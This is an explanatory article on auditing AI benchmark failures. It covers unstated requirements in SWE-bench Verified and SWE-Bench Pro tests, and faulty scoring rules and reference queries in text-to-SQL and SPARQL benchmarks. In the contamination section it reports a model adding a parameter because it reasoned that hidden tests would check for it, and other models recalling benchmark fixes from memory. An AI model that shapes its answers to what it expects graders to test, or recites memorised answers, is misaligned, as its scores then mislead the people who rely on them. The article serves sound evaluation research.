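# When low benchmark scores reflect dataset conventions rather than capability

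## Auditing failed answers: unstated requirements in coding benchmarks

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the outputs, which usually compares them with stored reference answers or runs tests on them. A system can score low because it cannot do the tasks. It can also score low because its correct answers depart from a dataset convention, which is a habit of the benchmark's reference answers (such as a name, a layout or a level of detail) that the task itself does not require. To tell the two apart, an evaluator should begin by reading some of the failed items and finding out why the outputs failed. Coding benchmarks are the best place to learn how, because several groups have audited the same two benchmarks and published their counts.

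Both are derived from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real bug reports and change requests ("issues") from open-source projects on GitHub. A system receives an issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The scorer then runs tests that the system never sees, taken from the pull request, the package of changes with which a human developer closed the issue. The pull request also supplies the reference answer, called the gold patch. To pass, a patch must make the failing tests succeed without breaking any test that succeeded before.

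For each task, a developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. If the tests depend on an unstated detail of that fix, such as the name of a new function or the wording of an error message, another patch can fix the bug completely and still fail. This is called a false rejection, meaning that the scorer marks a correct output wrong.

### Running the audit

1. Draw a random sample from all the failed items. Picking the failures that look odd will turn up faults but gives no rate.
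2. For each item, collect the task text, the hidden tests, the reference answer, the failed output and the error log, and find the line of the test that failed.
3. Have several reviewers label the item without seeing one another's labels. For each requirement that the output missed, the label is *stated* (the task text contains it), *inferable* (a competent person could work it out from the materials the system had, such as neighbouring code) or *neither*.
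4. Pass every item with a *neither* label to a second group, who try to overturn it.
5. Report the share of faulty items with a confidence interval, and publish the labels item by item.

Most of the difficulty is in labelling the requirements. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides a usable form for this. The reviewer lists each function, value, order and message that the tests require, and marks each one as settled by the specification (quoting the text), settled by convention or existing code (naming which), or open. For every open requirement, the reviewer must then describe a reasonable correct fix that would violate it. If the reviewer cannot think of one, the requirement is a harmless unmentioned detail. Aggarwal and Hu gave the form to two language models, which made 2,686 judgements at a total cost of $94, so a first pass is cheap. The form would work equally well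 for human reviewers.

Small samples give wide confidence intervals. If 18 of 30 sampled failures are due to unstated requirements, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions in small samples, runs from 42% to 75%. This is enough to show that unstated requirements matter a great deal, but the interval is far too wide to use for correcting the score.

Nobody else can remove the faulty items from a score unless the auditor publishes a label for each item. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for releasing the findings of its two 2026 audits without these labels. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that lists the hidden requirements its tests assume and gives a second score on any cleaner subset.

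### SWE-bench Verified, screened twice

OpenAI disclosed more about its first audit, which it described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers independently labelled each item on scales from 0 to 3 for whether the issue text was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels and removed any item with a 2 or a 3. It found that 38.3% of the items had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. Including other faults, the screening removed 68.3% of the items.

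One of OpenAI's examples came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of a deprecation warning that the issue does not mention. The developers chose that wording in a discussion that the system cannot read.

SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 items that passed screening. The best open-source set-up running GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one, with no change to the model. Easier items could account for part of the increase, but OpenAI also found that scores rose within individual bands of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible items from every band.

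By early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 items that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team re-checked any they flagged. They found material faults in 82 items (59.4%). The tests enforced particular implementation details in 49 items (35.5%) and checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for in 26 (18.8%). The other 7 faulty items (5.1%) had assorted problems.

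The item pylint-4551 shows how an implementation detail can make a sound patch fail. Pylint checks Python code, and its component pyreverse draws class diagrams. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that record what kind of value a variable holds. The reporter gives a short class whose argument `a` has the type `str`, and asks only that the diagram show `a : String`.

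The human developer who fixed the issue wrote a helper function named `get_annotation` in `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If a patch reads the type hints correctly and prints the right diagram, but does the work inside an existing function or under another name, Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests. The task text doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and the code before the fix doesn't contain it either, because the pull request introduced it. A model might guess the name by luck, as OpenAI acknowledges. The label on the form above is *neither*.

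Some tests check behaviour that the task description never requested. In sympy-18199, the issue describes one missing root in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the original pull request fixed three separate problems with that function, and its tests cover all three. Models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed on the other two. These failures result from missing requirements rather than naming or layout conventions, so an auditor who wants to know how much of a low score comes from dataset conventions should count such items separately.

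### From 138 items to 500

The widely cited figure of 59.4% is easy to misuse. It is the share of faulty items among the 138 that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tests cause failures, so faulty items are overrepresented in that group. If the other 362 items were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

That number is a lower bound, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items in 2026, and some of them probably have faulty tests that o3 happened to satisfy. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% erroneous items, and Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two language-model judges over all 500 items and counted an item as faulty only when both judges flagged it. This gave 117 faulty items, or 23%, with an interval of 20–27%. On items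 that human audits had already classified, the pair had caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, and nobody has measured the pair's accuracy on borderline ones.

The judges flagged faults in 85% of the items that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, compared with 5% of the items that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

Faulty items could explain most of a high-scoring system's failures, but a much smaller share of a low-scoring system's. A system that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified has 100 failures, and up to 82 of them could come from the items that OpenAI found faulty. A system that solves 40% has 300 failures. Even if it failed all 82 faulty items, they would account for only 27% of its failures, and the other 218 would need another explanation.

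Finding that a test is too strict does not show that any particular failed patch was correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore reran failed patches against loosened tests, which an auditor with access to the tests can also do. They had a language model loosen only the requirements that the judges had flagged, then checked that the loosened tests still failed the unfixed code and passed the reference answer. Of the 2,186 old failed patches they reran, 61% now passed (interval 52–69%). Because loosening any test lets more patches pass, they also applied the procedure to items that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. On inspection, many of that 29% looked like real failures that the weakened tests had let through.

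If every rescued patch counted as correct, each of the 30 best submissions would gain between 33 and 60 items, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. These figures are upper bounds, because a rescued patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

### How contamination supplies the missing detail

If the required detail is in neither the task nor the code, no system should pass except by luck. Yet the same 30 submissions solved the flagged items 31% of the time on average, against 88% for the rest. A model can pass such items through contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in its training data. The projects behind SWE-bench are public and popular, as are their later versions, which contain the fix, the function name and the release notes.

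OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, is from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 dated the parameter to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", noted that the code it was given might predate the change, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Knowledge of Django's history was enough for this, without exposure to the benchmark.

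Thirty-one items account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-item benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months. OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of the 31, so it is not known how many of the solutions came from memory. Its broader probe makes memory a likely source. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per item to prompt three other models for details, and all three reproduced a reference fix or the problem statement for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change to a Django username check from the item's identifier alone.

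Aggarwal and Hu point out that a system that passes an over-strict test may have recalled the required detail, but it may also have guessed it or inferred it from the repository. They found four items that their judges flagged as over-strict even though nearly all top submissions passed them. These items required details such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Models seem to share many coding habits with the developers who wrote the tests. To distinguish recall from inference, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to produce the required details from the issue alone, then again with the repository, and comparing models released on different dates. They have not yet run this experiment.

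An item isn't necessarily fair because another model passed it, although people often make this argument against audits. The other model may have had the answer in its training data. Two systems of equal skill can score several points apart because one was trained on more of Django's release notes, and the gap will look like a difference in ability.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its makers' reply

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark by the data company Scale AI, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Pro has 731 public items. To avoid testing for names that the issue doesn't mention, Scale AI gave each issue a list of requirements and a description of the interfaces that the tests use. In the first results, published on Scale Labs, the best models scored about 23%, while most top models scored above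 70% on Verified. Scale AI attributed the drop to Pro's greater difficulty and realism.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, advised against the switch. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen items and found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests, which in many cases barely touched the required function. The tests for one item required incorrect behavior because they came from a version of the project flipt in which the operator "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of", an error the developers later corrected. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the items were unsolvable, and had received no reply after raising the matter with the benchmark's repository.

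OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the company's subsequent audit of its own. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 items and flagged 286, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each item's code and test environment investigated repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged item, and they found 249 broken items, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall rate at "about 30%". Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is a rate for the whole benchmark, although only the flagged items were reviewed further.

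The post's example is a function that writes a table of contents. The task text specifies the exact format and gives sample lines that begin with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a system that follows the instructions fails. Reading the surrounding code would not justify departing from a written example.

Some broken items instead have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete patch. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. In eight months the best result on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, the latter being about 587 items. Only 482 items are sound by the engineers' count, so the leading system must have passed at least 105 broken ones, which lax tests help explain. An auditor who reads only failures will miss these false acceptances, where the scorer marked wrong outputs right, so an audit used to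 adjust the score also needs a sample of passes.

OpenAI ended its 8 July 2026 post (dated by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) by withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale's response matters because OpenAI has an interest here, since its own models lose points to faulty items.

The benchmark's makers, most of them at Scale AI, responded in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They did not dispute the estimate and went further, repairing 391 of the 731 items and discarding 89. The total of 480 is not a count of false rejections, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for instance by limiting which tests the scorer runs. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 items, and in 15 more the instruction contradicted the tests.

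They also showed that systems can solve a failed item once someone states the missing requirement. In an item from vuls, a security scanner, the task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two systems used the folder name, as instructed, and reported `Sample.app`. The test accepted only `Sample`. No system tested on the old version had solved the item. After an engineer added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

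On the repaired benchmark, the best of the eleven systems tested, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the items and the weakest solves 87.2%. Repair accounts for only part of these high scores, since the makers also dropped 89 items and wrote fuller instructions, and the models are newer and may have memorized the fixes. But on a subset of 51 hard items, all with checked instructions, scores still range from 52.9% to 98.0%, so the weaker systems' failures on those items need an explanation other than unstated requirements.

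One reason to start an audit from failed outputs is that some faults become visible only when a capable system writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. In their repair work, Dan and colleagues compared each instruction with the tests and the reference answer, and also read the failed runs of strong systems. Reading the failed runs turned up 39 faulty items that the comparison had missed. The best systems solved far fewer items in 2024, which may be why three reviewers cleared each of 82 faulty items in SWE-bench Verified that year.

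Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, found similar problems in a rougher check. It took 30 random items from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials. That matches the sum of the two rates, but they can be added only if both are shares of all trials.

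### Whether conventions belong to the task

There is a serious case for leaving the scores alone. Working engineers never receive a full list of what colleagues will expect of a change. They read the code around the bug, notice how the project names things and reports errors, and follow the same conventions. A system that cannot do this is a worse engineer, and a benchmark that spelled out every expectation would hide the weakness.

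Several benchmarks from 2026 rest on this view. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private code, on the grounds that every company has its own rules that an agent must learn to follow. The leading system solves 38.8%. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* can test for important codebase practices that the instructions leave out. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers set the criteria for an acceptable change. Cognition also reports from its own deployments that models struggle to respect unstated constraints. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, which suggests that the scores are, if anything, too high.

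METR's result is compatible with OpenAI's, because a scorer can both pass patches that maintainers would reject and fail patches that they would accept. METR did not test for the second error. It sent maintainers only the patches that had passed and assumed they would reject every patch that had failed. It called this assumption fairly reasonable, two weeks after OpenAI had published its audit of the hardest items.

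The objection is sound for real conventions, which a newcomer can observe, but `get_annotation` is not one, because nobody could have seen that name before the pull request introduced it. Two items that Aggarwal and Hu describe are stronger examples, because their tests reject patches that follow the project's own habits. In django-16667, a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. One sensible repair returns the submitted values, as the same field already does for other invalid dates, but the test accepts only the string `0-0-0`. In django-11790, the task is to restore a login form's limit on username length. Many patches stored the limit as the text `'255'`, as Django's own text field does, but the test accepts only the number 255, although the resulting web page is identical. Of 23 failed patches, 22 passed a looser test that checked the page instead.

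An unstated requirement is inferable if a competent person could have worked it out from what the system was given. OpenAI used this criterion in its audit of Pro, counting a prompt as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforced something "not reasonably inferable". Its agents had access to the repository so they could check whether nearby code resolved an ambiguity. If a system fails an item because it missed an inferable requirement, the failure still counts and is evidence about the system's attention to context.

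The word "reasonably" carries a lot of weight in that definition, and reviewers read it differently. Four counts exist for the same 731 items.

| Count | What the reviewers worked from | What they counted | Items of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Task text, tests, model attempts, repository | Any of four kinds of serious fault | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per item | Task text, tests, reference answer | The same | 249 (34%) |
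| Aggarwal and Hu, two language models | Task text and tests | A reasonable correct fix would fail | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues, contracted engineers | Task text, tests, reference answer, failed runs | Main defect is a requirement that the text omits | 141 (19%) |

The rows differ partly because they count somewhat different things and partly because reviewers disagree. OpenAI's agents and engineers examined the same flagged items under the same scheme, but their counts differed by 49, and the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Aggarwal and Hu's two models agreed well on the clear cases used for validation (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately across the full benchmarks (0.61 and 0.62). One model, used alone, flagged 18% of the items known to be sound. Engineers working for Dan and colleagues rejected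 the flags on 45 of the 200 items that automated audits had sent them.

A reviewer's verdict also depends on what the reviewer can see. Reviewers without the repository cannot find the convention that settles a detail, so they will call some fair items unfair. Aggarwal and Hu list this among the limits of their method. Reviewers who see the reference answer may instead call unfair items fair, because a choice looks obvious once one has seen it. Evidence on this second risk is limited. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their judges the reference fix, the judges agreed with each other more often, but their accuracy did not measurably change. Whether people behave the same way is unknown.

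Dan and colleagues require the instruction to state any behaviour that the reference answer adds and a hidden test checks, so nobody has to judge whether a clever reader could infer it. The instruction must not reveal how the reference answer achieves that behaviour. They then gave each repaired instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference answer, and added the repair to the benchmark only if the engineer's solution passed. An auditor can use the same blind test on disputed items. One success shows that the materials can be enough, while a failure by a competent engineer who had the whole repository is about the strongest evidence an auditor can get that a requirement is unfair. The test is slow, and the engineers' rulings on the 200 flagged items had already taken 404 hours, roughly two hours each.

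If the instruction states every requirement, the benchmark no longer measures whether a system can infer what a project leaves unsaid. The LessWrong audit had already criticized Pro's requirement lists for often going far beyond what the tests needed. Snorkel AI instead uses short, natural instructions and an agent that writes tests to suit each submitted solution. Function names then no longer matter, but the project's working practices still can. The older benchmarks have fixed tests, so an auditor has to accept their requirements as they are. If reviewers still disagree about what could be inferred, the auditor should report a range, such as the 27% to 34% from OpenAI's two reviews.

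## Checking the scoring rule and the answer key in database query benchmarks

In a database query benchmark, the system receives a question in ordinary language and writes a query to answer it. Coding benchmarks run tests on a system's output, but here the scorer usually compares the query with one stored reference query, or compares the rows the two queries return. Most of these benchmarks use SQL, the standard language for querying tables. Others use SPARQL, its counterpart for knowledge graphs such as Wikidata, which hold facts as linked statements.

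A correct query can fail because the comparison is too strict or because the reference query is wrong. The comparison is easier to check, because anyone with the system's saved queries and a copy of the database can rescore those queries under another rule without rerunning the system.

### One question, three queries

Take a small table of railway stations.

| name | line | opened |
|---|---|---|
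| Alder | Red | 1994 |
| Birch | Red | 2003 |
| Cedar | Red | 1987 |
| Dover | Blue | 1999 |

The question is "Which stations on the Red line opened after 1990?" The reference query is `SELECT name FROM stations WHERE line = 'Red' AND opened > 1990`, which returns Alder and Birch. Three systems answer as follows.

- Query A: `select name from stations where opened > 1990 and line = 'Red'`
- Query B: `SELECT name, opened FROM stations WHERE line = 'Red' AND opened > 1990`
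- Query C: `SELECT name FROM stations WHERE line = 'Red'`

| Query | Exact match | Normalised match | Execution match | Row-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same meaning, other wording) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (right stations, one extra column) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (ignores the year) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Exact match gives credit only when the output is the same string as the reference. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that putting two conditions in a different order is enough to score 0, as happens with Query A. Normalised match puts both strings in a standard format before comparing them. The version that *OptiSQL* (2026) uses standardises capital letters, spacing and the order of conditions joined by `AND`, so Query A passes. Some normalisers don't reorder conditions, and Query A would fail under those.

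Execution match runs both queries and compares the results, so it ignores the queries' wording but is still sensitive to the form of the results. Query B finds the right stations but adds their opening years, and under the usual rule a row containing "Alder, 1994" does not equal a row containing "Alder". The rule in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) rejects such an answer even earlier, as soon as the two results differ in number of rows or columns.

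Row-wise F1 gives partial credit. The scorer pairs the rows of the query's result with those of the reference result, then calculates precision (the share of returned rows that are right) and recall (the share of reference rows that the query found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) describes a system in which a language model explores a knowledge graph before writing a SPARQL query. The paper uses a version of row-wise F1 that does not penalise additional columns, so Query B gets full marks. Query C returns three stations, two of them right, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8.

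The 0.8 is a poor measure of Query C, which leaves out half of the question. If the table held a hundred old stations on the Red line instead of one, the same query would score 0.04.

Whether Query B should score zero depends on who uses the result. A person will ignore the column of years, but a program that expects a single column may break. The lenient rule also has a drawback, because it gives full marks to a query that returns every column of the right rows, even though the system never worked out which column answers the question. GRASP applies the lenient rule only up to 1,024 rows. Beyond that, pairing the rows takes too much computation, so the scorer uses ordinary F1, which penalizes extra columns.

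*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) scores the same outputs under a strict rule, under one that ignores column order, and under one that also allows additional columns. The increase at each step is how much the convention dropped at that step had lowered the score.

### Row order, limits, ties and yes/no questions

BIRD, one of the most widely used SQL benchmarks, compares the two results as sets of rows, so it ignores the order of the rows and how many times each one appears. That is right for the question about the Red line, but if the question had asked for the stations from oldest to newest, an unsorted list would still pass.

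A `LIMIT` clause caps the number of rows a query returns. Suppose 40 stations correctly answer a question that doesn't specify how many to list, but the annotator added `LIMIT 10` to the reference query to keep the output short. A system that returns all 40 has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Walter and Bast found cases in GRASP's results where the output and the reference differed only in this clause, and they call the resulting scores "unfairly low".

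Ties cause a related problem. A query for the newest station usually sorts by year and keeps one row. If two stations tie for newest, that query returns only one of them, while a more careful query returns both. BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, announced in July 2023 that both kinds of query would count as valid.

In SPARQL, an `ASK` query returns true or false and a `SELECT` query returns a list. For a yes/no question, a system may write a `SELECT` query that returns a row if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. When Walter and Bast evaluated their system GRASP in 2025, they accepted such queries and counted any non-empty list as a yes. That can reward a wrong query that happens to return something. In *GRISP*, a paper about a second system, Walter and Bast (2026) changed the rule to give a list query on a yes/no question a score of 0. They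 give this as the reason GRASP's scores on two Wikidata benchmarks differ slightly from those they published earlier. With GPT-4.1, GRASP's score on QALD-7 is 76.4 instead of 79.4, a difference of one or two answers on a test of about 50 questions.

### How far the metric alone can move a score

Other changes of metric have much larger effects. In *Jackal*, Frank, Gulati and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models translate 5,000 requests into JQL, the search language of the project-tracking software Jira, and scored the same outputs under three rules. The models averaged 0.08% on exact match, 9.9% on normalised match (which standardised only spacing, operators and keywords) and 51.7% on execution match. Someone who saw only the exact-match score would conclude that no model can write JQL.

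Execution match can also be far too strict. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tests SQL queries that call an AI model while they run. It reports that a manual check found 70% to 80% of all the queries correct, but that execution match accepted only 36% of the correct ones on one database system and 25% on another. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 36 and 15 queries, so they are rough.

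A lenient metric can hide real errors, as in the evaluation of GraphWalker, a system that searches Freebase (a discontinued knowledge graph that benchmarks still use) and returns the names of the answers it finds. Its developers compute F1 over words for every pair of returned and reference answers, then keep the highest score. If the reference is "University of Oxford", the answer "University of Cambridge" scores 0.67, and further wrong answers don't lower the score.

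In their 2026 paper on GRISP, Walter and Bast ran GraphWalker on 200 random questions from WebQuestionsSP, a Freebase benchmark. GraphWalker scored 89.1 under its developers' metric, close to the 88.6 they had reported for the full test set. When Walter and Bast instead compared the whole set of answers with the reference set and required each name to match exactly, the score fell to 42.2. On a second benchmark, ComplexWebQuestions, it fell from 85.0 to 35.6.

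Most of the drop on WebQuestionsSP comes from wrong answers. GraphWalker returned a median of five answers per question, while the median reference set has one. With one reference answer, one right answer among five gives an F1 of 0.33. Removing every wrong answer from GraphWalker's output would raise its score to 75.9. The low score is therefore mostly deserved, at least for a user who wants only correct answers, though a user content to find the right name among five suggestions would rate the system higher.

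Walter and Bast have a competing system, GRISP, but they first reproduced GraphWalker's published score, and they gave GraphWalker the main entity of each question, which GRISP had to find. Under the strict rule, GRISP scored 79.9 on the same 200 questions, almost 38 points higher than GraphWalker, even though GraphWalker's headline score was nine points higher than GRISP's.

### Wrong queries that pass by luck

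Without Cedar in the table of stations, Query C returns exactly Alder and Birch, so it now passes execution match although it still ignores the year. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) adds that the risk is greatest when the test data are sparse, since many different wrong queries then return nothing and match a reference query that also returns nothing.

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) reduced this risk by running each query on several databases.

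1. They made near-copies of each reference query by changing one element at a time, such as a number, a comparison sign or a column name, or by dropping a condition. This gave an average of 94 near-copies per reference.
2. They generated up to 1,000 random databases with the same tables and columns, and planted values from the reference query in them.
3. They kept a database only if it separated the reference from some near-copy that none of the databases already kept could separate.
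4. They counted an output as correct only if it agreed with the reference on every database they had kept.

For the question about stations, one near-copy would replace `> 1990` with `>= 1990`. The two queries can return different results only on a database with a Red line station from 1990, so the procedure would keep such a database. In Spider, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues studied, a single database failed to separate 5% of the near-copies from the original queries. With the 1,000 random databases, fewer than 1% remained unseparated.

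They also used the test suites to check Spider's official metric at the time, which compared queries clause by clause. Across 21 submissions, the metric wrongly rejected 2.5% of outputs on average and 8.1% in the worst case. One strong submission lost 8 points this way and ranked below five weaker ones.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random databases with a targeted search. A solver looks for a database with at most five rows per table on which the system's query and the reference query give different results. Both queries then run on that database to confirm the difference. Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this method to ten systems on BIRD's development set, which researchers use for their own testing. Scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the leading system dropped to fourth place.

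Luck explains only part of this drop in scores. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leader's queries that the search had separated from their references, and found that only 26% of the queries were wrong. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and in most cases the reference was wrong. On those figures, lucky passes account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that the leader lost, or between 2 and 5 points allowing for the small sample.

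One of the faulty references answers a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The annotator wrote the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, meaning to exclude two codes for normal results. The database treats the second half as false, so the query excludes only the first code. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to this reference. The query that Klopfenstein and colleagues print correctly excludes both codes, and it passed execution match only because the annotator's mistake made no difference in BIRD's data.

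On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed, but the search separated every one of them from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2. An auditor should look first at items where many systems disagree with the reference in this way. On another 294 questions, at least nine of the ten systems failed execution match. Klopfenstein and colleagues did not check the references for these questions, but they suggest that if most are also faulty, even a perfect system might not score much above 80%.

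An execution-match score can be higher or lower than a system's true accuracy, because the rule rejects some valid queries and passes some wrong ones, and some references are wrong. The smart-meter paper calls its strict version a lower bound because the rule rejects valid alternatives. Zhong and colleagues treat agreement on one database as an upper bound because wrong queries can pass by luck, and they assume the reference is correct. The score can't be treated as either bound until someone has examined a sample of the failures and a sample of the passes.

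### Auditing the answer key

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of reference queries. It covers the 498 distinct items of BIRD Mini-Dev, which the BIRD team selected from its development set, and 121 of the 547 items of Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. Those 121 are the items whose reference queries are public.

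In the first stage of the audit, an AI agent examined every item by running small checking queries on the database, and wrote a report on each. Two of the four researchers then independently reviewed every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, the researchers looked for the same mistakes in other items that used the same database, and added the errors the company Arcwise had found in an earlier audit of Mini-Dev.

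They found errors in 263 items of BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the Spider items (62.8%). The agent screened every item, so these rates apply to the full sets. The reviewers confirmed 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider. The agent missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise reported, so some of the items it passed probably contain errors too.

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. An item can have more than one.

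| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range, but `BETWEEN` includes them |
| The annotator misunderstood the data | 152 | 44 | The query looks up people who edited a post instead of its owner |
| The annotator's subject knowledge was wrong | 28 | 9 | The annotator equated grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten |
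| The question is ambiguous, or the required output is unclear | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

An error rate of 52.8% does not mean that the benchmark rejects half of all correct answers. BIRD supplies hints with its questions, and the hint for the school question defines grades 1 through 12 as K-12. A system that follows the hint reproduces the annotator's mistake and passes. Other errors do not change the query result on BIRD's data.

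For seven of the Spider items, the scorer rejects every answer that follows the question as written. The reference queries remove quotation marks from the output, and the scorer fails any query that leaves them in, though the questions never ask for their removal. This requirement is purely a dataset convention, like the function name `get_annotation` in the coding audits.

### What 100 corrected items can support

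To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from BIRD's 1,534-item development set and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They changed the reference query in 41 items, the question in 19 and the hints in 17. They also changed the database in six items so that wrong queries would no longer match by chance.

One of these items asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The reference query sorted the times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the data was long enough to expose the mistake. The question also did not specify which year's race it meant or whether to return the driver's name or number, so a system that returned the right driver's name would have failed. Jin and colleagues fixed the sorting, added an eleven-minute lap to the data, and rewrote the question to cover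 all years and ask for the driver's number.

They then ran all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce on both versions of the 100 items. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, with twelve systems scoring higher and four scoring lower. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, where it tied with GenaSQL. The former leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. GSR's score improved by 3%, but it dropped from fourth place to thirteenth because most of the others improved by more.

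CHESS gained 26 items and lost 7, for a net gain of 19. In 12 of the 26, Jin and colleagues had corrected only the reference query. CHESS's original query matched the corrected reference in 11 of those 12, so those 11 were false rejections in the strict sense. In the other 14 gains, Jin and colleagues had also changed the question or its hint, so CHESS was answering a clearer question. The 11 false rejections are therefore a better starting point than the net gain of 19 for estimating how many points CHESS lost to errors in the old answer key.

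Corrections lower a score when a system had been passing items for the wrong reasons. After the corrections, SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model (one that its developers trained further on examples of the task), passed 9 items it had previously failed and failed 13 it had previously passed, so its score fell from 56% to 52%. On two of those 13, it had made the same mistake as the annotator, counting rows without removing duplicates. Training on a benchmark's own examples could teach a system such habits, but two items are too few to show that this happened here.

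With 100 items, the 95% Wilson interval around CHESS's original score of 62% runs from 52% to 71%, and the interval around its corrected score of 81% runs from 72% to 87%. Because the same items appear in both versions, comparing the items each system gained with those it lost is more informative. CHESS gained 26 and lost 7, which is very unlikely to be chance, while SFT CodeS-15B gained 9 and lost 13, which could easily be chance.

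The evidence on rankings is weaker. Before any corrections, the ranking on the 100 items correlated strongly with the ranking on the full development set (0.85, where 1 is an identical order), so the sample represented the full set reasonably well. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, but with 16 systems, the uncertainty range is about −0.2 to 0.7. Each item is worth one percentage point, so changed results on two or three items can reorder systems with similar scores.

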